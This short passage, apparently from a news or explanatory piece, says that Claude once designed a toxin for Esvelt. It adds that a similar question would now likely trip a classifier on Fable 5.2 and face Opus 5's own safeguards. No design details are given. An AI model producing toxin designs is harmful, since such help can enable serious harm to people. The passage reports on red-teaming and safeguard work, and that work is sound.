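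A question about a toxin like the one Claude designed for Esvelt would now probably trigger the classifier on Fable 5.2. Opus 5 and its own safeguards would then have to detect the danger, and may refuse the request as well.
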